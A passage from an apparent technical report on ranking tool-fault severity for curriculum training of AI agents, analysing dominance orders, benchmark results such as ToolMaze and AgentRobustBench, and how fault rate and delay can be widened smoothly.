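One fault is at least as severe as another if it is no milder on any attribute. Let $x$ and $y$ be the profiles of two faults, each a row of four zeros and ones. Then

$$x \preceq y \iff x_i \le y_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, 2, 3, 4.$$

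Faults can be put in this dominance order without running an agent or judging which attribute matters most, but each fault's circumstances must be known because its name alone doesn't determine its attribute values. In the refund task, suppose the payment went through and the timeout hid the acknowledgement. Suppose also that `read_order` returns the same truncated record, or the same wrong price, on every retry, and that the agent can look up the original charge elsewhere. The ledger call reports success but leaves out one entry, and later entries go through normally. The shop has one payment service and one ledger, and the 403 is final.

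| Fault | Signal | Persistence | State | Fallback | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment timeout | Signalled | Transient | Changed | None | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Malformed order record | Signalled | Permanent | Unchanged | Available | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Wrong price | Silent | Permanent | Unchanged | Available | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Partial ledger write | Silent | Transient | Changed | None | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
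| Payment refused (403) | Signalled | Permanent | Unchanged | None | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

The malformed record counts as signalled because the damage is visible in the text.

Five faults make ten pairs, and the dominance order ranks three of those pairs. The wrong price is at least as severe as the malformed record because they differ only in that the wrong price is silent. The refused payment dominates the malformed record because the refused payment has no fallback. The partial write dominates the timeout because the partial write is silent.

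The other seven pairs have no order:

- The timeout is unranked against the malformed record, the wrong price and the refused payment. It changed the state of the world, but it clears on a retry and they don't.
- The partial write is unranked against the same three faults, for the same reason.
- The wrong price is silent and the refused payment has no fallback, so neither dominates the other.

The longest run of ranked faults has two members. This order therefore fails the first of the four conditions for range widening.

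The order would change under different circumstances. If the malformed record cleared on the first retry, its profile would be all zeros and it would rank below the other four faults, raising the number of ranked pairs to five out of ten. If the timed-out payment had never gone through, the timeout would rank below the refused payment as well as the partial write. The timeout's place in the order therefore depends partly on whether the payment went through, which the agent can't observe.

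Describing faults with more attributes leaves a smaller share of pairs ranked by the dominance order, because each added attribute is another way for two faults to differ in opposite directions. With two attributes there are four possible profiles, and the order ranks five of the six pairs. With four attributes it ranks 65 of 120 pairs, about 54 percent, and with five attributes about 43 percent.

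### Whether the worse value is always harder

Dominance would be a good guide to difficulty if moving one attribute from 0 to 1, with the others fixed, never made a task easier. This usually seems to hold for signal, and performance in ToolMaze dropped most sharply on silent faults. But a silent fault can be easier than an explicit one. A wrong delivery date in the order record has no effect on a refund, while an error message on the same call forces the agent to respond.

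Whether a failed call changed state is a less reliable basis for ordering faults, because its effect on difficulty depends on the agent. After a payment timeout, the "worse" case is that the payment went through. An agent that always retries gets this case wrong, while one that never retries gets it right and fails only when the payment did not go through. Mansoor and colleagues compared a baseline agent, instructed to retry failed calls without checking, with a software wrapper that first checks whether the effect has already happened. The check returns true, false or unknown, and the wrapper sends the call again only on false. Where that check works, state makes little difference to difficulty.

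Ordering faults by whether a fallback exists can also reverse, with the supposedly harder faults proving easier. ToolMaze counts a clean stop as success when a permanent fault leaves no other path, so an agent that gives up at the first error passes those tasks and fails the ones where a substitute exists. Ordering by persistence has reversed in Hutle and Schiper's field, where a well-known algorithm lets computers agree on a value when some of them crash permanently. Adapting it to computers that crash and recover took new mechanisms and a much more complicated protocol, although a temporary crash sounds milder.

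The three ranked pairs are therefore predictions to check on an agent. They are still useful for deciding which comparisons to run first and what result to expect.

### Would weights restore a full ranking?

A developer could give each attribute a weight and score each fault by adding up the weights of the attributes on which it has the worse value. The scores would rank all the faults, including the seven pairs that the dominance order leaves unranked. If the weights are positive, the ranking also agrees with the dominance order, since a fault that is worse on some attributes and milder on none always scores higher.

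But the choice of weights determines the order within each of the seven pairs. The table gives the scores under two sets of weights, with the weights in each set listed in the order signal, persistence, state, fallback.

| Fault | Weights 5, 1, 3, 2 | Weights 2, 7, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed order record | 1 | 7 |
| Payment refused (403) | 3 | 10 |
| Payment timeout | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong price | 6 | 9 |
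| Partial ledger write | 10 | 6 |

The first set puts the partial write at the top and the refused payment second from the bottom. The second set swaps them. Both orders respect all three ranked pairs. Of the 120 possible orders of the five faults, twenty respect those pairs, and positive weights can produce thirteen of those.

Adding the weights also assumes that each attribute contributes the same amount regardless of the others. But a missing fallback hardly matters when a retry will clear the fault, and matters a great deal when the fault is permanent. A developer could add a weight for the combination, but would need a source for that weight too.

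Weights based on harm rank faults by harm rather than difficulty, and the hospital teams' ratings in the previous section give reason to doubt how well people judge harm without observing it. Weights based on difficulty have to come from an agent's results. Sometimes one comparison is enough. For example, the refused payment and the timeout are both signalled and both lack a fallback, so ranking them only requires knowing whether permanence or a changed state is harder for the agent. Running the agent on both faults would show which is harder for that agent at that stage of its training.

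## Ordering faults by how hard agents find them

The dominance order predicts that a silent fault is harder than an otherwise identical one that produces an error message, and that a permanent fault is harder than an otherwise identical one that a retry fixes. Measurements from 2026 can test both predictions. They can also rank pairs of faults that the dominance order leaves unranked, if the ranking is consistent across agents and tests.

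### Signal and persistence in ToolMaze

The ToolMaze benchmark, from *When Tools Fail*, varies these two attributes. It has 400 base tasks, 100 in each of four shapes. A linear task is a chain of five to seven tool calls with no substitute for any of them. In the other three shapes, the agent can replace a failed tool with an equivalent, replace a whole sequence of tools with another, or make several such choices in one long task. Each task runs once with working tools and once under each of four kinds of fault, which are either signalled or silent and either transient or permanent.

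Signalled transient faults return errors such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable", and signalled permanent ones return "Tool Permanently Removed" or "Access Forbidden", for example. A language model wrote the false responses for the silent faults. Each error had to be detectable by common sense, such as a negative price or an update dated before the record existed, and had to change a value that a later tool would use.

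On linear tasks, a clean stop after a permanent fault counts as success. *When Tools Fail* tested nine models with a standard prompt and a failure-aware prompt, which warns of faulty tools and suggests how to handle them. The table gives success rates in percent for eight of the models with the failure-aware prompt. The ninth, GPT-5.5, behaves differently and comes up below.

| Model | No fault | Signalled, transient | Signalled, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
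|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 55.50 | 44.25 | 25.25 | 9.25 | 9.00 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 38.00 | 46.50 | 18.25 | 7.50 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 44.50 | 48.50 | 27.75 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.50 | 48.75 | 24.00 | 9.50 | 6.00 |
| GLM-5.1 | 74.75 | 66.25 | 37.00 | 14.75 | 17.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.00 | 71.25 | 46.75 | 25.50 | 19.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.25 | 75.50 | 39.50 | 27.75 | 25.25 |
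| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.75 | 65.25 | 42.50 | 43.25 | 34.00 |
| Average | 58.8 | 58.3 | 32.6 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Average, standard prompt | 59.5 | 49.8 | 24.7 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The averages fall from left to right under both prompts. With the failure-aware prompt, a signalled transient fault lowers success very little on average, because the error message reveals the fault and one retry fixes it. With the standard prompt, it can lower success a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 49.0 percent of these tasks with the standard prompt and 75.5 percent with the failure-aware one. For this model, a few sentences of instruction made a 26.5-point difference, which is larger than the average gap between signalled permanent and silent transient faults.

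### Which reversals are larger than chance

The order of the averages does not hold for several models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on silent transient faults than on signalled permanent ones, and GLM-5.1 did slightly better on silent permanent faults than on silent transient ones.

Each success rate comes from 400 tasks, apparently run once each. If the two sets of runs are independent, the difference between two success rates near 43 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The fault-free scores give a second estimate of the noise, because the failure-aware prompt applied only to runs with faults. Each model's two fault-free scores should therefore be repeats of the same test, and they differ by 0.75 to 3.5 points.

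Gemini's reversal of 0.75 points is three tasks out of 400, too few to be meaningful. GLM-5.1's reversal of 2.25 points is nine tasks, less than one standard error. With the standard prompt, GLM-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini also did better on silent permanent faults than on silent transient ones, but by at most nine tasks.

GLM-5.1's reversal may still reflect a real effect, because seven of the nine tasks are linear. On linear tasks it succeeded on 8 of 100 silent permanent faults and 1 of 100 silent transient ones. An agent in a linear task should stop after a permanent fault but not after a transient one, so an agent that stops whenever a result looks odd will pass the permanent version and fail the transient one. Gemini shows the same pattern more strongly. On linear tasks it passed 54 silent permanent faults and 41 silent transient ones, while on the long tasks with several choices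 it passed 17 and 33. The 13-point gap on linear tasks is a little under two standard errors and the 16-point gap on long tasks is over two and a half, so the second is the firmer result. Which fault is harder for Gemini probably depends on whether the task offers a way around the broken tool.

The reversal for GPT-5.5 is too large to be chance. With the failure-aware prompt, the model succeeded on 24 of the 100 long tasks under silent transient faults and on only 8 under signalled permanent ones. The gap isn't limited to long tasks. *When Tools Fail* also reports a recovery rate, the share of faults an agent handles correctly whether or not it finishes the task. Across all nine models, this averaged 38 percent for signalled permanent faults and 28 percent for silent transient ones. Removing the other eight models' rates from those averages gives GPT-5.5 a rate of about 44 percent for signalled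 permanent faults and 65 percent for silent transient ones.

Most models find a silent transient fault harder than a signalled permanent one, but at least one strong model finds it much easier. The models disagree most clearly on this pair, which is also the one pair that the dominance order leaves unranked when it uses only signal and persistence.

Whether a substitute tool is available matters at least as much as either attribute. With the standard prompt, the nine models succeeded on 1 to 9 percent of linear tasks under signalled permanent faults. When an equivalent tool was available, GLM-5.1's success rate rose from 3 to 67 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 5 to 68 percent. A ranking that lists "signalled permanent fault" as a single entry averages over this difference, so the entry's position depends on how many linear tasks the test contains.

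### Three measures and three worst faults

ToolMaze scores an agent mainly on whether it succeeds. Kraishan separated the stages of dealing with a fault in 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks. The tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, whose environments are real programs with stored state, such as a file system or a trading account. The models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and an ordinary model from the same family.

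Each trial contained at most one fault. A timeout returned a timeout error. A missing tool disappeared from the list of available tools, and an agent that called it was told it was unavailable. A renamed parameter caused an "unknown argument" error. Silent corruption returned a false value of the right type and shape.

Kraishan measured detection by having a language model read the tool's result and the agent's next words, then judge whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told whether there was a fault, and it agreed with a human on 86 percent of a sample. An agent counted as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. Extra steps are those beyond the number taken in fault-free runs.

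| Fault | Detected | Recovered | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

The first row is the baseline for the others. Agents wrongly detected a problem in 26.8 percent of cases where the tool had worked. Because two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time, a recovery rate of 60 percent is close to the best possible on this measure.

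Silent corruption is the hardest fault to detect, a missing tool is the hardest to recover from, and a renamed parameter adds the most steps. These results are not equally solid. The 33-point gap in detection between timeouts and silent corruption is large, and the two faults occurred at about the same point in the run. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, since recovery from the other three faults stayed within the variation between fault-free runs. The extra steps are reported without confidence intervals, so the renamed parameter may not add more steps than the missing tool.

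A missing tool or a renamed parameter has an effect only if the agent calls the affected tool, which happened in 71 and 74 percent of trials, respectively. These faults also tended to occur later, at a median of step 5 rather than step 2. Part of the difference between faults may therefore come from when and where they occurred.

Detection was also a poor proxy for recovery. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their ordinary counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but they recovered at about the same rate. A developer who ranked faults by detection would be using a measure that can change while the agent's success does not.

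Recovery is the relevant measure for range widening because the boundary test scores success. By recovery alone, silent corruption is one of the mildest faults in this study, whereas silent faults were the hardest in ToolMaze.

### Why silent corruption did so little damage in one study

The two studies disagree because they differ in what happens to the false value after the agent reads it. Kraishan changed only the value returned to the agent, and left the environment as a successful call would have left it. If the agent only repeats the false value to the user, the environment still ends in the right state and the trial counts as a recovery. In ToolMaze, a later tool uses the false value, and every task ends with an action such as sending an email or booking a flight. An agent that misses the error passes the false value to that tool, and the task fails.

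Suppose the refund agent calls `read_order`, which reports the $80 lamp at $112. If the customer only asked what the lamp had cost, the agent emails the wrong price but leaves the payments and the ledger untouched, so it passes a test that checks only their end state. If the customer asked for a refund, the agent pays out $112 and enters it in the ledger. The difficulty of the same fault therefore depends on the task and on what the test counts as success.

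Warnings also had different effects across the studies. In a second set of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning, Kraishan told the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. Detection of silent corruption hardly changed, going from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. In ToolMaze, the failure-aware prompt raised Gemini's success on silent transient faults from 6.75 to 43.25 percent.

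This may be partly because the ToolMaze prompt is more specific. It tells the agent to look for missing fields and implausible values, and what to do if it can't complete a step. The false values in ToolMaze were also meant to be obvious, while a number that has moved by 20 to 60 percent may look ordinary. The choice of model probably matters too, since the weaker models in ToolMaze gained little from the prompt. A warning can only help an agent catch an error that is visible in the response, so "silent wrong result" covers faults of very different difficulty.

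### Six error messages and 21 models

Zhou and colleagues ran a narrower test in AgentRobustBench. They gave 199 short tasks to 21 models, intercepted the first tool call and returned one of six error messages. They then scored the agent's next response, giving full credit for a correct repeat of the call and none for anything else.

All six faults are signalled, a retry clears each of them, and none changes the state of the world. Even "malformed output" is signalled, because the agent sees a message that the response could not be parsed instead of the broken text. The six faults therefore have the same profile in the dominance order and differ only in the wording of the message. The table shows the percentage of correct responses for the average of all 21 models and for three individual models.

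| | No fault | Malformed output | Timeout | Server error | Schema mismatch | Rate limit | Authentication error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 21 models | 66 | 52 | 51 | 43 | 36 | 23 | 17 |
| o4-mini | 71 | 67 | 62 | 61 | 52 | 7 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71 | 27 | 71 | 28 | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| TL-CodeLLaMA-2 | 65 | 42 | 31 | 25 | 28 | 31 | 36 |

Excluding one outlier model, Zhou and colleagues' results vary more between error types than between models, although they write that the types differ little compared with the models. Average scores for the six types run from 17 to 52 percent. Averaged over the six types, the outlier, which was trained only on examples of correct tool calls, scored about 2 percent, and the other twenty models scored between 29 and 50 percent.

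Rate limits and authentication errors are the two hardest fault types for 18 of the 21 models, but their order varies by model. Authentication errors are harder for 11 models, rate limits are harder for 9, and one model scores the same on both.

There are also large exceptions among individual models. Qwen3.5-9B handles timeouts as well as working tools but gets only 27 percent of the malformed-output cases right. TL-CodeLLaMA-2 does better on authentication errors than on timeouts or server errors. With 199 tasks, the 95 percent margin on each figure is about plus or minus seven points, so the 45-point gap for Qwen3.5-9B is too large to be sampling noise, but the five-point gap for TL-CodeLLaMA-2 between authentication errors and timeouts could be.

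The scoring rule may explain the consistent part of the order better than difficulty does. After an authentication error, which reports invalid or expired credentials, a sensible agent might well stop and tell the user, but AgentRobustBench gives no credit for that. The rate-limit message reports that the agent has made too many calls, which discourages an immediate retry. The low scores for these two errors thus partly measure how readily a model obeys an error message. In ToolMaze, by contrast, an agent that receives "Access Forbidden" on a linear task passes by stopping.

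Permission errors were also the hardest type for the agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested, but this isn't clear independent support for ranking them last. The error is permanent in that testbed and transient in AgentRobustBench, so the agent has to respond in opposite ways. Neither study counts an honest report of failure as a correct answer. If they did, permission errors could easily move to the other end of both rankings.

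### Anchoring a scale to one agent

Since each agent gives its own ranking, a developer could pick one agent as a fixed reference and define severity by its results. Let $R$ be the reference agent, and let $S(R, 0)$ be its success rate with working tools. The severity of a fault $x$ is then the drop that the fault causes in that agent:

$$\text{sev}_R(x) = S(R, 0) - S(R, x).$$

In the AgentRobustBench figures, with o4-mini as the reference, severity is 4 points for malformed output, 9 for timeouts, 10 for server errors, 19 for schema mismatches, 61 for authentication errors and 64 for rate limits.

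Image recognition has an older example of anchoring. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a set of test images degraded by 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels each. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. They therefore divided each classifier's error on a corruption by AlexNet's error, using that 2012 network as the baseline. A value below 1 means the classifier makes fewer errors on that corruption than AlexNet.

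Dividing one agent's failure rate by a reference agent's also works for tool faults. TL-CodeLLaMA-2 fails on 69 percent of timeout cases and o4-mini on 38 percent, a ratio of 1.8. On authentication errors, TL-CodeLLaMA-2 fails 64 percent of the time and o4-mini 90 percent, a ratio of 0.7. These ratios allow a fair comparison between agents, but they also show that the two agents have different weaknesses, and choosing a different reference would not change that.

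Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, use a reference agent to set the strength of the disturbance instead of to score it afterwards. One language model, the generator, rewrites tool results and user messages to make them noisier. Its weights stay fixed, and only its instructions, $\theta$, change. The reference agent is o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The method searches for the instructions that hurt o3 most while leaving the task solvable:

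$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}\big(A_{\text{ref}}, \mathcal{G}(x; \theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}\big(\mathcal{G}(x; \theta)\big) = 1.$$

Here $\mathcal{G}(x; \theta)$ is the noisy version of the input $x$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}$ measures how far the reference agent's performance falls. Wang and colleagues then freeze the instructions and use them to generate noise for every model they test. They expect noise that disrupts a very capable agent to be hard for other agents too.

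That expectation held on $\tau^2$-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Tool noise lowered the score of o3, the reference agent, by 13 points, from 0.70 to 0.57, and every other model lost more. But the losses varied widely. With the same noise, Claude 4.5 Sonnet with reasoning lost 16 points, falling from 0.73 to 0.57, and Qwen3-Max with reasoning lost 31, falling from 0.87 to 0.56.

Anchoring solves some problems. It gives every fault a number, so any two faults can be compared, which is the first of the four conditions for range widening. The numbers stay the same as the trained agent changes, so "severity 20" means the same thing throughout training. Developers who use the same reference, tasks, prompt and scoring rule can compare their curricula directly. Because the numbers are differences between success rates, the distances between them are meaningful, unlike the distances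 between ranks.

But that meaning is specific to the reference agent. The second condition for range widening, that success must not rise as severity increases, has to hold for the agent in training. If a developer used the o4-mini scale to train an agent like TL-CodeLLaMA-2, the curriculum would introduce server errors early and authentication errors late, although this agent handles authentication errors better than server errors. Passing at the "authentication error" edge would then be weak evidence that the agent can handle the server errors inside the range.

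The scale would also have a large gap, because none of the o4-mini figures fall between schema mismatches at 19 points and authentication errors at 61. The third condition, that a small enough step exists, therefore fails for these six faults. A fixed scale also needs the reference model to stay available. If a company withdraws a hosted model or changes it without notice, nobody can place a new fault on the old scale. A model with public weights avoids this problem, though it may be weaker than the agents the scale is meant for.

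### Does the order survive training?

The fourth condition is that the order holds as the agent learns, since an anchored scale is safest if the trained agent's own ranking stays close to it. ToolMaze, Kraishan's trials and AgentRobustBench all measure finished models, so none follows a ranking through a training run. AgentRobustBench comes closest, because it includes the same small model before and after several kinds of training.

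The base model is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has three billion parameters. ToolRL is a version of it trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct tool calls. The figures are percentages of correct responses.

| | Malformed output | Timeout | Server error | Schema mismatch | Authentication error | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54 | 54 | 40 | 36 | 20 | 19 |
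| After ToolRL | 57 | 48 | 34 | 38 | 11 | 7 |

The order is almost unchanged. Server errors and schema mismatches swap places, but the gap between them is about four points each time, well within the margin of error. A version trained on tasks with misleading tool descriptions and typos also keeps the original order. Training the same model to imitate correct examples, however, lowered its scores on all six errors to between 1 and 4 percent, too low for any ranking to mean much.

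This is mild evidence that a ranking can stay the same after training on something else. It is a weak test of the fourth condition, because none of these versions encountered runtime errors during training, whereas a curriculum would train the agent on the faults it ranks. For example, an agent that learns to retry after every error would improve on all six errors in AgentRobustBench at once, and the differences between them could disappear.

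A more direct test would take little compute for a model of this size. Zhou and colleagues saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights, every five steps in training runs of about 150 steps. Running one checkpoint through their benchmark of 3,721 cases took about five minutes on a single graphics processor, so re-ranking the faults at thirty checkpoints would take two to three hours. Getting enough tasks would be harder. To separate two faults whose success rates are near 50 percent and five points apart, at two standard errors, a developer needs about 800 tasks per fault, four times as many as AgentRobustBench has. With fewer tasks, some faults would seem to change rank from one checkpoint to the next even if the agent had learned nothing.

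## Fault parameters that can be widened smoothly: rate, delay and persistence

Any ranking of fault types by difficulty depends on the agent, the tasks and the scoring. A developer can avoid ranking types by fixing the type and widening a number that controls how the injector applies it. Three such numbers suit most signalled faults: how often the fault occurs, how long the tool takes to answer, and how likely a retry is to clear the fault. A developer can always compare two values of a number, so all three meet the first condition for range widening. The developer still needs to check the other conditions, which are that success never rises as the setting gets more severe, that a small enough step exists, and that the order still holds after training.

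### Rate and the length of the run

Let $p$ be the probability that the injector breaks any one tool call, and let $n$ be the horizon, the number of calls in a run. If the draws are independent, the chance that a run contains at least one fault is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A fault need not ruin the run. Suppose the agent recovers from each fault with probability $r$, and a single unrecovered fault makes the task fail. Each call then does lasting damage with probability $p(1-r)$, and the chance of getting through the whole run is

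$$S = \big(1-p(1-r)\big)^n.$$

If an agent sometimes fails even when its tools work, its success rate is $S$ times its fault-free rate. The table uses $r = 0.8$.

| Fault rate per call | At least one fault, 5 calls | At least one fault, 50 calls | Success, 5 calls | Success, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 92.3% | 95.1% | 60.5% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 99.5% | 90.4% | 36.4% |

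Raising the fault rate from zero to 5 percent lowers success by about 5 percentage points for a five-call agent and about 40 for a fifty-call agent. The fifty-call agent's success falls another 24 points when the rate rises to 10 percent, and 15 more when it rises to 15 percent. The largest drop comes at the start of the range, where a curriculum begins.

In the formula, success falls steadily as $p$ rises if $r$ stays the same. Measurements mostly match this. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, with and without faults in 40 percent of tool calls. The model did worse with faults in 69 of the 70 comparisons, and the exception was a 6-point gain on a set of only 50 tasks. They also lowered the fault rate in stages from 40 to 5 percent, and both systems they tested improved.

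Success could still rise with the fault rate if one fault helped the agent handle another. A timeout early in a run might lead the refund agent to check later results more carefully and catch a wrong price. A developer who mixes silent and signalled faults should check for this effect. With only one type of signalled fault, more faults probably wouldn't help.

### Widening the number of faults per run

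Most of the trouble with $p$ comes from the horizon, and a developer can remove it by widening the expected number of faults per run, $f = pn$, instead. Substituting $p = f/n$ gives

$$S = \left(1-\frac{f(1-r)}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-f(1-r)},$$

which hardly depends on $n$. One expected fault per run means a rate of 20 percent for a five-call task and 2 percent for a fifty-call task. With $r = 0.8$, the agent succeeds on 81.5 percent of the short runs and 81.8 percent of the long ones.

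Equal steps in $f$ still do not lower success by equal amounts, because each extra expected fault multiplies success by the same factor, here 0.82. Success falls from 100 to 82 to 67 to 55 percent as $f$ goes from 0 to 3. But the developer can make the steps as small as they like, so the third condition holds. A step of 0.1 lowers success by at most 2 points when $r = 0.8$, and by at most 8 points for an agent that recovers from only one fault in five.

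The number of calls in a run, $n$, isn't known in advance, but a developer can estimate it from fault-free runs of the same task and set $p = f/n$ for that task. The estimate will be a little low, since recovery takes extra calls and each of those can fail too. A developer can also draw the number of faults first and then scatter them over the expected length of the run. Kraishan's trials, which inject at most one fault at a chosen step, are the simplest version of this second method.

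When the number of faults per run is capped, a curriculum that raises the fault rate past a certain point mainly makes the faults come earlier. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues allow at most five random faults per run. In a run of fifty calls, a rate of 20 percent already reaches that cap almost every time, and the fifth fault arrives after about 25 calls on average. Doubling the rate to 40 percent adds almost no faults but moves the fifth one up to about the twelfth or thirteenth call.

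### ReliabilityBench and its four levels

*ReliabilityBench* grades faults by rate, with four intensity levels labeled 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The configured failure rates at these levels are 0, 7.5, 17.5 and 27.5 percent, so level 0.2 has 2.3 times the faults of level 0.1, although the labels imply a ratio of 2.

The levels also change which faults occur. The light level has timeouts, high latency and empty responses. The medium level keeps timeouts but replaces the other two with rate limits, partial responses, changed data formats and stale data. The heavy level adds "cascading failures" and suspended accounts. Multiplying the overall fault rate by the timeout share shows that timeouts hit 3.0 percent of calls at the light level, 4.4 percent at the medium and 4.1 percent at the heavy. An agent whose only weakness was timeouts would therefore find the heavy level slightly easier than the medium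 one. A developer who wants a smooth scale has to hold the mix of faults fixed while raising the rate.

The experiments used only the levels 0 and 0.2, so they can't show the shape of the curve between them, but they do allow a rough check of the formula. The benchmark compares ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion agents, which also reflect on their failures and try again. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. These counts cover explicit errors such as timeouts and rate limits, which make up half of the medium mix, or 8.75 percent of calls. Fault-free runs averaged about 4.2 calls. With these numbers, the formula predicts that success falls by 6.8 percent for ReAct and 11.5 percent for Reflexion, compared with reported falls of 7.5 and 10 percent.

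The match is partly luck. Each agent ran 120 times per model at each level, so 7.5 percent is about nine runs. The calculation also ignores the other half of the faults, which altered a response without producing an error message. Those faults may have done little damage in such short tasks.

*ReliabilityBench* also ran each fault type alone at level 0.2 to find the most damaging one. Agents passed 98.75 percent of runs with only timeouts, 97.5 percent with only partial responses, 93.75 percent with only rate limits, and 96.25 percent with the mixture. The paper concludes that rate limits have the highest impact and suggests that mixing faults may help agents adapt. But each figure rests on 80 runs, so the best and worst types differ by only four runs, and the mixture's pass rate is close to the average of the three types. The experiment is too small to rank the types or to show that mixing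 helps.

### What happens when the rate is too high in training

The formulas describe how an agent performs under faults, but a curriculum also has to avoid faults so frequent that they hold back learning. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, a 10 percent error rate during training held back learning, but a 5 percent rate did not. The final test had no faults, so these results measure how much the faults interfered with learning the travel-planning task itself.

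Successful example runs for this task averaged 9.2 tool calls. If the trained model makes about as many, raising the per-call fault rate from 5 to 10 percent raises the expected number of faults per run from 0.46 to 0.92, and the share of runs with at least one fault from 38 to 62 percent. The same rate affects more of the harder tasks, which the agent is least able to finish. Those tasks took 11.7 calls, so at 10 percent about 71 percent of them would contain a fault, against 60 percent of the easy ones.

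The study attributes the damage to missing rewards, since an agent that rarely completes a run gets little signal about what it did right. That explanation fits a three-billion-parameter model that solved only about half of the test tasks even without faults, and a stronger agent might tolerate more faults. Because the fault rate was fixed throughout, the runs do not show whether the same model could have handled a 10 percent rate after starting at zero.

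Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) did start at zero in *Learning to Act under Noise*. They train an agent on groups of attempts at the same task, some with working tools and some with disturbances, and compare the success rates of the two sets. When the gap for a type of disturbance falls below 5 percentage points, they raise its difficulty, which for tools means how often the disturbances occur, and the share of attempts that contain it, up to a maximum of half. This widens the fault range for an agent's tools much as ADR would, but ADR compares the score at the edge of the range with fixed thresholds, so a low score can come from a hard task rather than a hard fault. Comparing with clean attempts at the same tasks avoids this problem.

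Under the rate formula, an agent that always succeeds without faults reaches a 5-point gap when $f(1-r)$ is about 0.051. This allows about a quarter of a fault per run at $r = 0.8$, one at $r = 0.95$ and five at $r = 0.99$. The rate therefore rises automatically as the agent learns to recover, and the order of the settings stays the same, as the fourth condition requires.

On a noisy version of a retail customer-service benchmark, an eight-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 36.4 percent of attempts, compared with 31.8 percent for the same learning algorithm without the disturbances. The method also disturbs the simulated user's messages, so the gain can't be credited to the tool-fault rate alone. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of training with any disturbances.

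Measured error rates can help a developer decide where the range should end. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool returns, of which 24,510 (14 percent) were errors. At that rate, a five-call run would have about 0.7 errors and a fifty-call run about 7. The agents may have caused some of these errors themselves, for example by passing bad arguments, and real errors tend to cluster, which the formulas don't account for. Still, 14 percent is a better-grounded rough target for the outer edge than a round number.

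### Delay and the time limit

Suppose every call to `read_order` takes 20 seconds longer than usual, and the client software that makes the call times out after 30 seconds. The agent receives the same record it would have received without the delay. This is still true at 29 seconds of delay, but at 31 seconds the agent sees a timeout instead. A 30-second limit is realistic, since the shell tool in the testbed of Kaynar and colleagues has one.

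A fixed delay meets the first two conditions, because a longer delay never makes the task easier. It fails the third, because delays below the client's timeout don't make the task harder, while delays above it make every call time out. For the same reason, the "high latency" faults that make up 30 percent of the light mix in *ReliabilityBench* may have no effect if the client waits long enough.

The remedy is to draw a new delay for every call from a spread-out distribution and widen its average. With an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones increasingly rare, a mean delay of $\mu$ and a time limit of $L$ give

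$$P(\text{timeout}) = e^{-L/\mu}.$$

The table compares the two methods for a limit of 30 seconds, ignoring the tool's own running time.

| Mean delay | Timeouts, fixed delay | Timeouts, exponential delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0% | 0.2% |
| 10 s | 0% | 5.0% |
| 20 s | 0% | 22.3% |
| 29 s | 0% | 35.5% |
| 31 s | 100% | 38.0% |
| 40 s | 100% | 47.2% |

Raising the mean delay from 29 to 31 seconds now adds 2.5 percentage points to the timeout rate, instead of 100. The timeout rate depends only on the ratio of mean delay to time limit, so tools with different limits can share one scale.

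ADR's sampling rule doesn't achieve this. It draws each parameter uniformly once per episode, so with a range of 0 to 31 seconds, only about 3 percent of ordinary episodes would have a delay beyond the 30-second limit. But the boundary test fixes the delay at the edge of the range, 31 seconds, so every call times out. The agent would fail the test, the edge would move back below 30 seconds, and the range would stay where the agent learns nothing from delays. To avoid this, the parameter under test has to be the mean of the delay distribution, and individual delays have to stay random during the test.

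Akkaya and colleagues built their robot delays in this way. The simulator chose among the possible action latencies with equal probability, so after a fifth latency was added, only one draw in five used it, even in a boundary test. They also had a separate delay in milliseconds, calculated as a base value times two random factors, one drawn per episode and one drawn at each step. ADR parameters set the base value and how far the factors spread around 1.

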